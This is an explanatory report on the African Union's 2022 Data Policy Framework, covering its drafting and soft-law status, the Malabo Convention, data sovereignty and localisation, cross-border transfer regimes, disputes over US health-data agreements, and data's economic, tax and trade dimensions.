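# The African Union Data Policy Framework of 2022 and data governance across Africa

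## What is the African Union Data Policy Framework, and what force does it have?

The African Union Data Policy Framework is a document that advises African Union (AU) member states on how to govern data. The AU, an organisation of 55 states, published it in July 2022. It covers the laws, regulators and infrastructure a country needs to protect data, share it, send it across borders and earn money from it. It is not a treaty, and no state has a legal duty to follow it.

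The African Union's *AU Data Policy Framework* (2022) contains two sets of recommendations. The first is for member states, which are to turn the continental policy into national law, institutions and budgets, a step AU documents call domestication. The second is for the AU Commission, the Union's secretariat in Addis Ababa, and the regional economic communities, which are sub-regional blocs such as ECOWAS in West Africa. Their tasks include creating a mechanism for cross-border data flows and a common scheme for categorizing data.

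### How the AU made the framework

The framework grew out of the Digital Transformation Strategy for Africa, the AU's 2020–2030 plan for digital technology. The Executive Council, made up of member states' ministers (usually foreign ministers), endorsed that strategy on 6–7 February 2020 in decision EX.CL/Dec.1074(XXXVI). In the same decision, the Council told the Commission to lead work on a continental data policy and to bring the result to a committee of communications ministers in 2021. The Council gave data policy no special prominence among its requests. The summary in the African Union's *Report of the 4th Ordinary Session of the STC* (2022) lists it on the same line as guidelines on privacy, guidelines on internet services that run over telecom networks, and a plan for radio spectrum.

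Amani Abou-Zeid, the AU commissioner for infrastructure and energy, oversaw the drafting. GIZ, the German government's development agency, and Research ICT Africa, a think tank in Cape Town, provided financial and technical support. The acknowledgements also name contributors from about a dozen other bodies, including the World Bank, the European Union, the mobile operators' association GSMA and the African Network of Data Protection Authorities. During 2021 the Commission held an open online consultation and a public webinar, and experts from member states commented on the text at a virtual workshop. Vellum's *Data Policy Framework for Africa*, an account of the draft before its adoption, already describes a guideline of high-level principles for countries to apply at home, so the drafters do not seem to have intended binding rules that governments later weakened.

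A draft dated September 2021 went to communication and ICT ministers, who met by video on 27 October. Thirty-seven of the 55 states took part, but Nigeria, the continent's most populous country, did not. According to the African Union report, participants skipped the opening ceremony to concentrate on getting a quorum. The Central African bloc was the only regional economic community present, although the framework relies on these blocs to help states carry it out.

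The ministers praised the draft but did not adopt it that day. They gave member states one month to send comments and directed the Commission to circulate the text again and finish it. Their declaration also asked governments to domesticate the framework once the AU's organs had adopted it, and to set up national working groups on data policy. The Executive Council endorsed the framework at its session of 2–3 February 2022, in decision EX.CL/Dec.1144(XL). The AU published it on 28 July, according to Power Law Africa's *African Union publishes the AU Data Policy Framework* (2022).

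### Legal status

A treaty binds the states that ratify it, meaning those that formally accept it under their own constitutional procedures. The African Union's *AU Data Policy Framework* (2022) has no ratification procedure. The legal database AfricanLII files it as a "policy" and groups policies under soft law, meaning texts that guide conduct without creating enforceable duties. The framework describes itself as "principle-based guidance" for states to adapt to their own conditions, and countries are expected to meet its demands progressively. The first step in its implementation plan is for member states to adopt the framework, which would make little sense if the Council's endorsement had already committed them.

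The framework is not a pact between governments, though some of its wording could suggest one. Commissioner Abou-Zeid writes in the foreword that African countries "agree to put in place the needed mechanisms and regulations" for data to flow across the continent, and the guiding principles use "shall", as treaties usually do. But a commissioner's foreword cannot create obligations for states, and "agree" is better read as a statement of political intent. That intent still matters, since the Council that endorsed the text consists of the member states' ministers.

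When the Council endorsed the framework, it stressed in the African Union's *Decision on the Reports of the Specialized Technical Committees* that the decisions which followed "should not bear any financial, legal and structural implications to the AU". This clause concerns the Union's own budget and offices, and it is standard wording that also appears in the equivalent 2021 text, the African Union's *Decision on the Reports of the Specialised Technical Committees*, so it does not prove that the framework is non-binding. It does mean that endorsement alone gave the Commission no new money and no new body, even though several of the recommendations call for new continental mechanisms.

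### The Malabo Convention

The AU has a binding instrument that covers some of the same subjects. Its Assembly adopted the Convention on Cyber Security and Personal Data Protection in Malabo, Equatorial Guinea, on 27 June 2014. The framework describes the Malabo Convention as not yet in effect and urges states to ratify it as soon as possible, as the foundation for common rules on processing data.

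That description is now out of date. Mauritania deposited the fifteenth ratification on 9 May 2023, and the convention was due to take effect 30 days later, on 8 June, according to Power Law Africa's *African Union* (2023). It entered into force that month. The convention took nine years to enter into force, whereas the framework went from mandate to endorsement in two.

Entry into force changed the legal position of a minority of states. The African Union's official status list (2024), dated 8 July, shows 16 ratifications and 21 signatures. Thirteen countries, including Nigeria and South Africa, had signed but not ratified, so they were not parties. Another 26, among them Egypt, Ethiopia, Kenya and Morocco, had done neither. Chatham House's *The AU can help African countries adopt the UN cybercrime convention* (2025) still gives 16 in October 2025. The Youth Democracy Cohort, which campaigns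 for ratification, puts the figure at 20 for 2026. The official list is better evidence but older, so it is safest to say that at least 16 states have ratified, and perhaps as many as 20.

Chatham House blames the slow uptake on the treaty's structure. The treaty combines electronic transactions, personal data protection and cybersecurity, so a government that is content with only two of these parts must still accept the third. African countries have generally passed separate laws on cybersecurity and data protection. They also define cybercrime differently and apply different standards of evidence.

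The convention's age is also a problem. In October 2021 the communications ministers directed the Commission both to revise the convention and to speed up its entry into force, but governments have less reason to ratify a text that ministers want revised. The framework's drafters preferred additional protocols, which would leave the main text standing. The 2014 text nonetheless took effect in 2023, and Diallo, in *Entry into Force of the Malabo Convention*, argues that it needs continual updating. Others put ratification first. allAfrica's *Gambia* reports that Janet Sallah-Njie, vice-chair of the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, called on governments to join urgently.

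For states that have ratified the Malabo Convention, the continental duties on personal data come from the convention, and the framework adds advice. For most other states, the framework is the AU's main guidance on the subject, and the enforceable rules come from national or regional law. Binding commitments also have practical limits. allAfrica's *Africa's Cybersecurity Gap Is Not a Treaty Problem* (2026) points out that evidence of cybercrime may be spread across a bank, a telecom company and several jurisdictions, and that legal commitments alone do not get it to investigators quickly.

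### Why the drafters went beyond privacy law

Most African lawmaking on data before 2022 dealt with privacy. The framework's drafters estimated that 32 of the 55 countries had some form of regulation to protect personal data, and the regional blocs had their own texts, such as a 2010 ECOWAS act and a 2013 model law for southern Africa. The framework is broader and covers personal, non-personal, industrial and public data.

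One reason was that, according to the Framework, no African country had a single law covering every aspect of data. Five branches of law each dealt with part of it: data protection, competition, cybersecurity, electronic communications and transactions, and intellectual property. These can conflict. With an insurer's customer database, for example, data protection law gives the customers rights over their records, while the insurer may claim copyright in the compilation and a competition authority may want rivals to have access. The Framework cites a South African case between two financial firms, Discovery and Liberty, as a way to resolve such conflicts. Under the Framework's interpretation, personal data in such a dispute belongs to the customer, and neither competitor can shut the other out.

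The framework also treats privacy law as too narrow for its aims. Privacy law protects individuals from misuse of their data, but it does little to encourage the use of data or spread the benefits. Its main tool, individual consent, is weak where many people cannot read the terms they are accepting. Some interests in data also belong to communities rather than individuals. The framework therefore calls for "positive enabling regulation" in addition to prohibitions.

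The African Union Data Policy Framework says African states have largely been "standard takers" in global governance, working under rules and technical standards set by others. In its account, data-rich countries usually regulate first, five American companies (Facebook, Apple, Microsoft, Google and Amazon) use their advantage in every market, and trade partners push for both free data flows and intellectual property rights over data. The framework proposes that African governments agree on common positions before they negotiate.

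The diagnosis is plausible, though the Framework argues it in general terms and allows for exceptions. The Framework also shows how hard the habit is to break, since its definition of consent matches, almost word for word, the one in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law.

### Personal and non-personal data

The annex defines personal data as information relating to an identified or identifiable person. A person can be identified indirectly, for example through an ID number or physical, economic or cultural characteristics. The annex does not define non-personal data, so the category covers everything else, such as rainfall readings or the total value of a country's mobile-money payments.

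The framework's rules on processing, such as collecting no more than necessary, apply only to personal data. The treatment of other data depends on its category and the access rules for that category. Genetic data can be personal or non-personal. The framework classes the genetic data of an identifiable human as sensitive, which calls for the strictest handling, but it treats population-level genetic data, and that of plants and animals, as neither sensitive nor personal.

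The Framework warns that anonymised data, which has had identifying details removed, may become identifiable again as mathematics and computers improve, so the line between personal and non-personal data can move. It leaves national data protection authorities, which enforce privacy law, to tell companies where that line is. Unless these authorities coordinate, two neighbouring countries could classify the same dataset differently, which is one reason the Framework calls for the African Union Commission to develop a common categorisation scheme.

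### The seven principles

Seven principles guide the framework:

- Cooperation: states exchange data and make their systems interoperable, so that a database in one country can work with a database in another.
- Integration: data moves within Africa free of legal barriers, except those that security, human rights or data protection make necessary.
- Fairness and inclusiveness: all Africans share in the opportunities and benefits, and governments respond to people whom technology has marginalised.
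- Trust, safety and accountability: data systems are secure and ethical by design, and those who run them answer to the people the data describes.
- Sovereignty: African countries gain the capacity to manage and govern their own data. The term has other senses elsewhere in the text.
- Comprehensive and forward-looking: policy encourages investment and innovation through infrastructure, skills and harmonised law.
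- Integrity and justice: governments ensure that the collection and use of data are lawful and just, and that nobody uses data to discriminate unfairly.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *The African Union's Data Policy Framework*, a guide to the framework, notes that the principles apply mainly to member states but extend to other stakeholders. The drafters did not rank the principles, so a government that restricts data exports in the name of sovereignty and a neighbour that objects in the name of integration can both cite the framework.

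The executive summary gives a different list of principles, including transparency, fair competition, accessibility and data quality. The summary of the September 2021 draft uses the same wording. A reference to "the framework's principles" may therefore mean either list, although the body of the text gives the seven above.

### The parts of the document

Section 5 contains the framework itself. Most of its topics begin with a statement of the problem, followed by recommendations and then actions. The part on "enablers", the conditions for creating value from data, is more than twice as long as the part on data governance.

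| Part | Pages | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Sections 1–4 | 1–17 | Mandate, vision and analysis of Africa's data economy |
| 5.1–5.2 | 18–20 | Guiding principles and kinds of data |
| 5.3 | 21–46 | Enablers: infrastructure, digital identity, regulators, competition, trade and tax |
| 5.4 | 46–56 | Data governance: control, protection, access, security and cross-border flows |
| 5.5 | 57–61 | Continental and regional bodies, and links to the African Continental Free Trade Area |
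| 5.6 | 62–64 | Phases of implementation and who leads each |
| Annex | 69–71 | Working definitions |

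## What does the framework say about controlling, protecting and moving data?

The framework is meant to give African states authority over their data while letting data cross borders as freely as possible. To reconcile these aims, it treats control as depending more on law, skills and enforcement than on where the servers are. Most of the detail is in section 5.4, and the earlier part on trade compares transfer rules.

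### Three meanings of data sovereignty

The framework's guiding principle on sovereignty is that African countries should be able to "self-manage their data". By this standard, a country that lacks engineers, regulators or the contractual right to retrieve its own records does not have sovereignty over its data, even if the records are stored in its capital.

Section 5.4.1.1 defines data sovereignty by territory, saying that a state should protect and control data "generated in or passing through national internet infrastructure". The framework distinguishes a weak form, in which the private sector leads on data protection and the emphasis is on digital rights, from a strong form, in which the state leads and the emphasis is on national security. "Weak" and "strong" describe the state's role, not how well data is protected.

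In section 5.4.5, on cross-border flows, the framework uses "sovereignty" to mean that a country's law governs the data that resides there. It concedes that modern data movements challenge this idea.

These definitions can give different answers in a single case, so a government can pick the one that suits it. Suppose a patient in Uganda enters symptoms into an app, and the data travels through Kenyan cables to a data centre in South Africa. Under the territorial definition, Uganda has a claim because the data originated there, and Kenya has one because the data passed through it. If sovereignty depends on where the data is stored, South African law applies. If it depends on capacity, Uganda is sovereign as long as it can audit, retrieve and delete the data, wherever it is.

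If the law that applies to data depends on where the data is stored, a government's surest way to apply its own rules is to keep data in the country. The African Union Data Policy Framework mostly advises against keeping data in the country. It instead recommends that states make agreements with one another that set standards and provide recourse when someone breaks them, and it adds that states need the practical ability to enforce these standards. It also affirms each state's right to make digital rules that protect its security and stop outsiders from unfairly exploiting its resources and markets.

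### The case against general localisation

Data localisation is a legal requirement to store or process data inside a country. The framework calls it the "artificial erection of legislative barriers to data flows" but does not rule it out. It says governments should weigh the costs of localisation against its benefits, check it for harm to human rights, and design any measure through a risk assessment that includes civil society.

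In some countries, a localisation rule could require far more storage than the national data centres have. A rule that demands only a local copy makes companies pay for duplicate storage. A stricter rule that keeps all data in the country leaves the data more exposed to cyberattacks and foreign surveillance, according to the framework. New data centres also harm the environment.

Section 5.4.4 of the African Union Data Policy Framework argues that data security depends on laws, technical standards, encryption and access controls, so storing data in its home country does not in itself make it safer. The framework warns that states may "erroneously" describe home storage as data sovereignty when it is really protectionism.

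This is a good answer to the claim that storing data at home keeps out hackers, but a weaker answer to worries about legal access. If data is governed by the law of the place where it is stored, records kept abroad are subject to foreign law, however good the firewall is. The framework also does not explain why foreign surveillance should be a greater danger to data stored at home than to data stored abroad.

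As a compromise, the framework advises governments that want data localisation to name the types of data it covers and let the rest move. It cites Nigeria's rules for certain financial data and Australia's for certain health data. The Future of Privacy Forum also reads the text as discouraging broad localisation requirements while leaving room for narrow ones. Not all governments have followed this advice. ECDPM, a European think tank that works on relations with Africa, finds that states often apply continental digital policies inconsistently and that some restrict data flows through localisation.

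### Data protection principles

Whatever a state decides about location, the drafters want its law on personal data to follow nine principles. They list them with little explanation, but most are familiar from privacy law:

- Consent and legitimacy: an organisation needs the person's agreement or another lawful basis.
- Limitations on collection: it gathers only the data it needs.
- Purpose specification: it states in advance what the data is for.
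- Use limitation: it does not later use the data for something else.
- Data quality: it keeps the data accurate.
- Security safeguards: it protects the data from loss, theft and tampering.
- Openness: it is open about its practices and reports incidents such as breaches.
- Accountability: it answers for following the rules.
- Data specificity: the rules make clear which types of data they cover.

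The framework describes minimisation, which means collecting as little personal data as possible, as one of the most effective ways to reduce harm, since data that was never collected can't be leaked. It also says developers should assess the risks to personal data before they deploy a new technology, and build privacy into its design.

The framework keeps consent as a protection but also looks for others, on the grounds that clicking a button linked to long legal terms may not amount to informed consent.

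The framework recommends that states explore data trusts. In an ordinary legal trust, a trustee holds assets for other people and has a legal (fiduciary) duty to act in their interests. A data trust applies this arrangement to data. For example, patients in a district could place their records under a trustee who negotiates with researchers, refuses bad terms and checks compliance, so that no patient has to monitor a hospital or drug company alone. The framework does not specify who would appoint the trustees or who would pay them.

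The African Union Data Policy Framework also points to community and collective rights. A dataset can harm a group even if it names no one, for instance when an algorithm trained on it treats everyone from one area as a bad credit risk. The framework calls this wider concern data justice, which covers who is visible in data, who is missing from it, and who suffers discrimination as a result. It gives no procedure for a community to refuse a use of its data, so this part of the text is much less developed than the part on individual rights.

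### What regulators should be able to do

The framework calls for each country to have an effective data protection authority. Regulators should be independent of both the state and industry, and funded by money they raise themselves or receive from parliament. Independence from the state matters because the state is often the largest holder of personal data, and governments should obey the same rules as companies.

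The authority should be able to enter and inspect premises. It should also have these corrective powers:

- warn an organisation that a planned use of data would probably break the law;
- reprimand one that has already broken it;
- order an organisation to tell people about a breach of their data;
- restrict or ban the processing of personal data, temporarily or permanently;
- suspend transfers to a foreign recipient that lacks adequate protection.

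The framework calls for deterrent penalties and help for victims who seek compensation. It says that Africa has few data protection authorities and that many of them lack resources or full powers. It suggests that a poorly funded regulator might rely on other agencies for enforcement. That saves money, but the regulator could lose some independence if the other agency answers to a minister.

The framework also recommends that these authorities have a remit over data sovereignty. This could put a regulator in a difficult position, because it would have to defend the state's control of data while also protecting citizens from the state.

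### Three regimes for sending data abroad

For transfers of personal data, the drafters compare three models, drawing on work by Ferracane and van der Marel and by the World Bank.

| Regime | How it works | Advantages | Costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open (United States, APEC) | Little prior approval; companies follow voluntary industry standards | Light regulation and the most flexibility; best suited to trade in digital services | Standards multiply with no guaranteed minimum; people have limited rights; regulators must catch abuses afterwards |
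| Conditional (the EU's GDPR) | Data moves once the transfer meets set safeguards | Balances protection with openness; strong individual rights; clear rules | Organisations must meet conditions in advance, which can add paperwork and slow trade |
| Limited (China, Russia) | Government approval and local storage or processing | Serves national security and state control of public data | Strict approval procedures; may bring open or hidden localisation |

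All three models depend on working infrastructure, skilled staff and, according to the framework's comparison, people with the digital skills to give consent. That last assumption fits poorly with the doubts the framework itself raises about consent. The conditional model also requires international cooperation and enough geopolitical influence to enforce the conditions, which the EU has but a small African state acting alone may not.

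Conditional regimes usually rely on adequacy, a finding that the receiving country protects personal data well enough. The sending country's data protection authority typically makes this finding. If the receiving country has no data protection law, the sender and recipient can instead write the necessary duties into a contract.

The framework adds reciprocity as a "central principle" for cross-border flows, so that each country protects the data it receives from the other. This requires commitments on both sides, whereas under adequacy one state may approve a neighbour that does not approve it in return. Reciprocity gives governments a reason to pass good laws, but it could also shut out the 23 states that, by the framework's estimate, had none.

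#### A clinic and a laboratory

A clinic in one member state might need a laboratory in another to test a patient for drug-resistant tuberculosis, and might want to send the patient's record with the sample.

Under an open regime, the clinic sends the record immediately, following whatever privacy standard it and the laboratory have adopted, and the patient gets a quick diagnosis. If the laboratory later leaks or sells the record, the regulator in the clinic's country can respond only after the harm is done, and the laboratory is in another country.

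Under a conditional regime, a clinic that wants to send a record to a laboratory abroad must first check whether its regulator has found that the laboratory's country protects data adequately. If so, the clinic can send the record. If not, it needs a contract that binds the laboratory to protect the data. A large hospital can handle this easily, but a rural clinic may have nobody who can draft the contract.

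In a country with a limited regime, the clinic applies to the government for approval. Officials may refuse, or they may require the full record to stay on a domestic server. The clinic might then send the sample under a code number and keep the patient's name in the country. This regime gives the state the most control, but the patient may wait longer for treatment.

The test result is also personal data, and the law of the laboratory's country governs its transfer back to the clinic. Open rules in the clinic's country are therefore little help if the laboratory's country requires government approval for the transfer.

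#### Can states choose separately and still harmonise?

The African Union Data Policy Framework leaves the choice of regime to each state, in line with its "sovereign and development priorities". It also says that member states "must establish a unified legal approach" offering protection across the continent. These two positions are compatible only if the states' choice is limited.

States could share a minimum standard and add stricter rules of their own. For example, a state might require extra safeguards for children's data but accept transfers of all other data that meet the common standard. The framework recommends parts of such a system, including minimum standards for transfers, common data categories and common criteria for adequacy. The Malabo Convention could provide part of the legal basis. The framework treats trade agreements as insufficient on their own, so it does not leave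 the matter to what became the Digital Trade Protocol of the African Continental Free Trade Area.

Common criteria would also save a lot of work. If each of 55 states had to assess the other 54 separately, they would need 2,970 assessments, but if they accepted one another's findings they would need only 55, one for each state.

Limited regimes are harder to harmonise. When officials decide each transfer at their discretion, a clinic cannot use a shared adequacy standard to predict whether its request will succeed. Harmonisation is still possible if a few states use this model for narrow categories such as military data, but probably not if many use it for all personal data. The framework's recommendations on adequacy and on suspending transfers already assume something close to a conditional regime, so states have less choice than its comparison of regimes suggests. More detailed rules are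 still being prepared, and experts from member states began reviewing a draft framework on cross-border flows on 1 December 2026, according to Panafrican News Agency's *AU begins talks on cross-border continental data sharing regulations*.

### Health data

Health data is a difficult case for the framework because it is among the most sensitive personal data and also among the most useful to share. The framework recommends distinct treatment for it but warns against special rules that do not fit with a country's general data law, which create isolated stores of data and raise costs. It leaves the health rules themselves to later policy.

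Africa CDC, the AU's public health agency, has led that work. Member states validated its African Continental Health Data Governance Framework in October 2026 (allAfrica, *AU Member States Validate African Continental Health Data Governance Framework*, 2026). The framework is meant to guide national laws and allow health data to be shared securely for disease surveillance and care. It is not yet in effect. Africa CDC still has to add the agreed amendments, and it expects the AU's policy bodies to consider the text in 2027, after which countries would implement it.

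The proposed design is federated, meaning that each country normally keeps its own database and answers agreed requests from others, without a central pool of records. During a cholera outbreak, for example, neighbouring health ministries could exchange daily case counts by district while patient files stayed where they were. allAfrica describes the aim as sharing across borders without giving up oversight of national systems. This fits the idea of sovereignty as capacity well, since each country has to run a system good enough to answer the requests. Federation is less useful to the clinic and the laboratory, because a doctor treating one patient needs that patient's record rather than a case count.

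#### The dispute over US health agreements

While Africa CDC was consulting on these rules, the United States was negotiating access to African health data country by country. After dismantling its aid agency, USAID, it began to offer health funding through new bilateral agreements. *U.S. health aid meets resistance across Africa* (You, Gao and Xu, 2026) reports that the United States had signed more than 30 of these agreements worldwide by July 2026, worth $20 billion. The article was published by Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, which has an interest in reporting American setbacks, but American and African outlets confirm its main point, that data access became a condition of aid or a subject of dispute.

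Uganda accepted such a deal in December 2025. *Digital Colonialism* (Lerner and Barry-Jester, 2026) reports that the United States is to have direct access to nine of the country's health data systems for seven years, including the central repository and the system for individual electronic medical records. Uganda is to receive $1.7 billion over five years, less than it received before, and the amount will fall each year. Experts told the reporters that the agreements were vague and lacked standard protections against misuse. The United States replies that the data will be aggregated and anonymised, and that access to it helps keep people safe.

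Kenya's High Court suspended the country's health agreement with the United States on 19 December 2025. Washington had pledged about $1.6 billion over five years and Kenya about $850 million, and *Datakolonialisme* (Spillebeen, 2026) reports that Kenya was to make medical data available for seven years. The Court of Appeal set the High Court's orders aside in October 2026 because it considered interrupting treatment for HIV, tuberculosis and malaria the greater risk, according to allAfrica's *Court of Appeal Clears Kenya-U.S. Health Deal for Implementation Pending Appeal* (2026). However, You et al. had reported in July that the court lifted the suspension in May, so the sequence is not entirely clear. The judges did not settle the underlying dispute. *US Envoy Defends Kenya Health Data Deal* (The Rio Times, 2026) reports that in late November the US envoy, Carla Benini, was still defending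 the data as anonymised while the privacy case continued.

Other governments refused health deals with the United States. Zimbabwe withdrew from talks in February 2026, and Ghana declined to sign in April. Zambia shelved its agreement in May after the United States insisted on pairing it with a deal on critical minerals. allAfrica's *Namibia Rejects U.S. Health Deal Over Data Concerns* (2026) reports that Namibia objected on grounds of sovereignty, privacy law and control of biological resources, with more than N$730 million for HIV and tuberculosis programmes at stake. The United States replied that the Namibian agreement would involve only aggregate data.

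Most data protection rules do not apply to data that is truly aggregate, such as the number of HIV tests in a province. But direct access to a system of individual medical records reveals more than a monthly table of totals, so it needs stronger safeguards. The AU Data Policy Framework had already warned that anonymisation is insufficient without strong legal rights and a regulator able to enforce them.

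Ghana shows what such a regulator can contribute. Arnold Kavaarpuo, who heads the Data Protection Commission, told You and colleagues that the proposal covered dashboards, reporting tools and data models as well as health datasets, and would have let ten US entities use them without prior approval from Ghana. He called this "outsourcing the health data architecture of the country to a foreign body". His complaint is about the capacity to govern a system. A localisation law would not have resolved it, because foreign officials could still have consulted the records from abroad if they were stored on servers in Accra.

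Zimbabwe also objected to a lack of reciprocity. Its government spokesman, Nick Mangwana, said the country would have shared data and biological resources with no guarantee of access to the resulting vaccines or treatments, and that the United States offered no epidemiological data in return. This objection goes beyond the framework's idea of reciprocity, which is mainly about equal protection, but it is close to the drafters' wider aim of sharing benefits fairly.

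The framework gives a government good reasons to object to such terms, but no money to replace the aid. The Kenyan judges put continuity of treatment first, and Uganda would probably have lost more than a billion dollars by refusing. Accepting can also harm public health. The Kenyan activist Nelson Amenya told Spillebeen that after the plans became public, many people refused to give their information to community health workers. This is one campaigner's account, but if it is right, the deal weakened the data collection it was supposed to support.

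### The 2026 calls to keep African data in Africa

Participants at a meeting of African ministers in Tangier in April 2026 called for "sovereign data", meaning data stored, processed and governed within the continent. allAfrica's *Africa Pushes for Data Sovereignty and Digital Independence* (2026) reports that they wanted more data centres and large AI facilities, so that more of the economic value of African data would stay in Africa.

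Their best argument is that countries that depend on foreign companies for storage and computing have little leverage over terms, and that another country's law may govern their records. Philip Thigo, Kenya's special envoy on technology, added that imported AI models may fail to capture African languages and conditions. They also argue that local capacity will not develop unless governments create demand for it. The AU framework partly supports them, since it recommends regional data infrastructure to host advanced technologies.

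The argument for caution is that requiring local storage does not create the data centres needed for it. Adil El Youssefi, chief executive of Africa Data Centres, said in Tangier that the continent needs ten times its present capacity. He has a commercial interest in that figure, but the drafters had also concluded that capacity was short. If governments require local storage before there is enough capacity, local companies will pay more for a worse service, and start-ups will suffer more than the American firms that can afford to build. Digital Watch's *Open Forum #14 Data Without Borders?* reports that Vincent Olatunji, Nigeria's data protection commissioner, argued at an Internet Governance Forum session that full localisation is impractical. At the same session Souhila Amazouz, the AU official who coordinated the framework's drafting team, spoke of plans for regional data centres.

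The two sides' positions are closer than their slogans. Requiring data to be stored somewhere in Africa is less strict than requiring it to be stored in each country, and it would let small states share a data centre. Mozambique's communications minister, Américo Muchanga, told the Tangier meeting that governments must decide which data stays in the country and which they can share, much as the framework advises. The order of steps matters most. Governments would avoid most of the costs the framework warns of if they first built capacity and then set narrow requirements for the data that needs them.

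Participants in Tangier also proposed "data embassies", shared facilities where a country could store data abroad and remain sovereign over it. Small economies could then avoid the expense of building their own data centres. But the host government would have to agree not to apply its own law to the data, which departs from the framework's rule that the law of the place where data is stored applies.

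## How does the framework treat data as an economic resource, including for trade and AI?

The African Union Data Policy Framework supports the movement of data because it treats data as an input to economic growth. It says that raw data has little value, and that firms and governments create value by processing it, sharing it and combining it with other data.

### Data as an economic good

One example is M-Pesa, the Kenyan mobile-money service, which records who paid whom, when and how much. Analysts used these records to design savings and loan products for subscribers, and to build credit profiles for small farmers, who usually cannot get a bank account. A farmer with no payslip could then borrow for seed based on several seasons of payments.

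A lender, an insurer and a ministry planning rural services could all use the same records, because analysing data does not use it up. Economists call such a good non-rival. A bag of fertiliser is rival, because a farmer who spreads it on one field cannot use it on another.

The African Union Data Policy Framework calls data "naturally non-excludable", meaning that nothing inherent in data prevents many people from using it, and so classes it as a public good. It acknowledges that companies and governments try to exclude others by technical and legal means.

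This second claim is weak. A street light is a public good because its owner cannot practically stop passers-by from using it, but a payment service can easily stop outsiders from using its records by keeping them on its own servers. *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data*, a 2020 article by the economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti that the drafters cite on another point, also starts from non-rivalry but reaches a different conclusion. In its model, a firm may hoard data for fear that a competitor will use it to displace the firm, and society loses the other uses. Jones and Tonetti find that giving consumers property rights over their data can bring results close to the best possible, since people can sell the same data to many firms while weighing their own privacy.

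Most of the framework fits Jones and Tonetti's account, in which data is excludable, better than its own definition of data as non-excludable. The framework complains that global platforms refuse to share transaction data and that control of data keeps new firms out of markets. Neither would be a problem if data were non-excludable. The definition makes more sense as a policy aim, because the framework adds that governments can make some data open to all, as they do when they publish statistics under an open licence.

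#### The Namibian medicine claim

The framework's largest figure for the value of open data is almost certainly wrong. OpenUp, a South African civic technology group, worked with a regional medicines programme on a tool that compared drug prices. According to the framework, the tool showed Namibia's government differences in what it was paying for nifedipine, a common blood-pressure drug, and the government then negotiated a saving of US$1 billion a year.

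Namibia had about 2.5 million people when the drafters were writing, so the saving would have been about US$400 per person per year on a single drug. That adds up to roughly US$1 billion a year, about as much as the country's entire health spending, public and private. The drafters may have confused currencies or added zeros. It is still believable that open data lowers drug prices, since a government that knows what other buyers pay can bargain harder, but the example isn't a reliable guide to how much open data is worth.

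### Opening up hoarded data

Data portability gives users the most direct role of any remedy. A person could obtain their data in a machine-readable format and take it elsewhere, so a driver for one ride-hailing app could move her ratings to a competitor. The framework calls for a similar right for non-personal data, so that a business can change cloud providers without losing its records. It acknowledges that the benefits are unproven. One customer's data is of little use to a competitor that needs data from millions, and an exported contact list or chat history also reveals other people's information.

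The framework proposes that platforms and cloud providers license large datasets on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms when their data has become essential for entering a market. For example, if a new lender could not assess borrowers without one company's payment histories, that company would have to license those histories to everyone at a reasonable price and on the same terms. Licensing addresses data hoarding more directly than portability does, but it requires a regulator able to decide which datasets are essential and what price is reasonable. The framework provides no method for either decision.

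The framework also recommends that competition authorities consider security and privacy as well as prices. If two data brokers merge, lenders may pay less for credit checks, so an authority that looked only at prices would approve the merger, even though a single breach could then expose most of the country's borrowers.

The framework is inconsistent about big platforms, and a regulator could cite it to support either blocking or allowing a merger like that of Facebook and WhatsApp. In the part on infrastructure, the framework cites those two companies as an example of mergers that strengthen near-monopolies and make it almost impossible for local firms to compete. In the part on regulators, it describes WhatsApp as an innovative product that improves consumer choice, and it warns authorities against applying traditional competition rules too mechanically.

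Intellectual property law can also restrict the use of data. Some courts grant copyright in a database because compiling it took effort, while others require creativity. The framework would limit copyright to original work by human authors and protect only the selection and arrangement of the data, so that anyone could reuse the facts. It would bar companies from using copyright or trade secrets to control personal data, and would let competition law override such rights in other data. Contracts in which people sign away their data protection would generally be unenforceable.

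These limits would help new firms, but they could also reduce the reward for collecting data. The framework acknowledges elsewhere that policy must preserve incentives to invest in data infrastructure, but it does not explain how a company that spends heavily on soil surveys, for example, would recover its costs once competitors could copy the readings.

### Taxing the data economy

African users help global platforms make profits that African governments mostly cannot tax. International tax rules usually let a country tax a company's profits only if the company has a sufficient link to it, such as a physical presence. Many platforms have only small local subsidiaries that provide administrative support and own none of the valuable software or data. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, leads the talks on changing these rules, and the framework counted only 23 African participants.

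Several governments went ahead with their own taxes, some on platforms' digital services and others on mobile-money transactions or the use of apps such as WhatsApp and Facebook. The framework objects most to taxes that fall on users, which it says slowed the spread of internet access and restricted free speech. It recommends that African states harmonise digital taxes regionally, align them with global rules, and use the new revenue to abolish excise duties on social networking and data services.

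To tax a platform, governments need to know how much business it does in their country, and platforms are unwilling to tell them. The framework therefore suggests a public data fund. Member states and private partners would pay for systems to extract transaction data and keep the data as a shared regional resource for tax and other purposes.

The fund would not solve the main problem, because a government that builds a collection system may still have no legal power to make a foreign platform supply the data. A regional store of transaction records would also be the kind of single point of failure that the framework says competition authorities should prevent. The framework does not specify who would control access to the records.

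### What the drafters asked of the trade negotiations

The framework was written while African governments were preparing further talks under the African Continental Free Trade Area (AfCFTA), the agreement to create one African market for goods and services. It treats standard rules on data flows as a precondition for the agreement's benefits. It also calls for the e-commerce protocol to support the other AfCFTA agreements and fit with existing laws.

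Many of their specific requests concerned the competition and intellectual property protocols. They wanted the competition protocol to set minimum standards for access to non-personal data that companies treat as their own, and to let authorities consider how market structure affects security and privacy. They wanted the intellectual property protocol to include the limits on copyright and trade secrets described above.

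The framework expressed doubt that trade agreements "alone" could govern data flows because existing ones had not produced binding, universal or interoperable rules. A trade agreement can bar a government from blocking a data transfer, but it does not by itself create a regulator who can investigate when the recipient leaks the data.

### The Digital Trade Protocol

The AU Assembly adopted the agreement, by then called the Digital Trade Protocol, on 18 February 2024. The same month, the Executive Council endorsed guidelines on integrating data into digital trade, which the African Union says are in line with the Data Policy Framework.

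Article 20 of the African Union's *AfCFTA Protocol on Digital Trade* requires states to let data, including personal data, cross borders when a business or individual from a participating state needs the transfer for digital trade. Article 22 bars them from making such a business use local servers as a condition for trading. If Ghana and Togo were both parties, a Ghanaian online shop could keep its Togolese customers' records in Accra.

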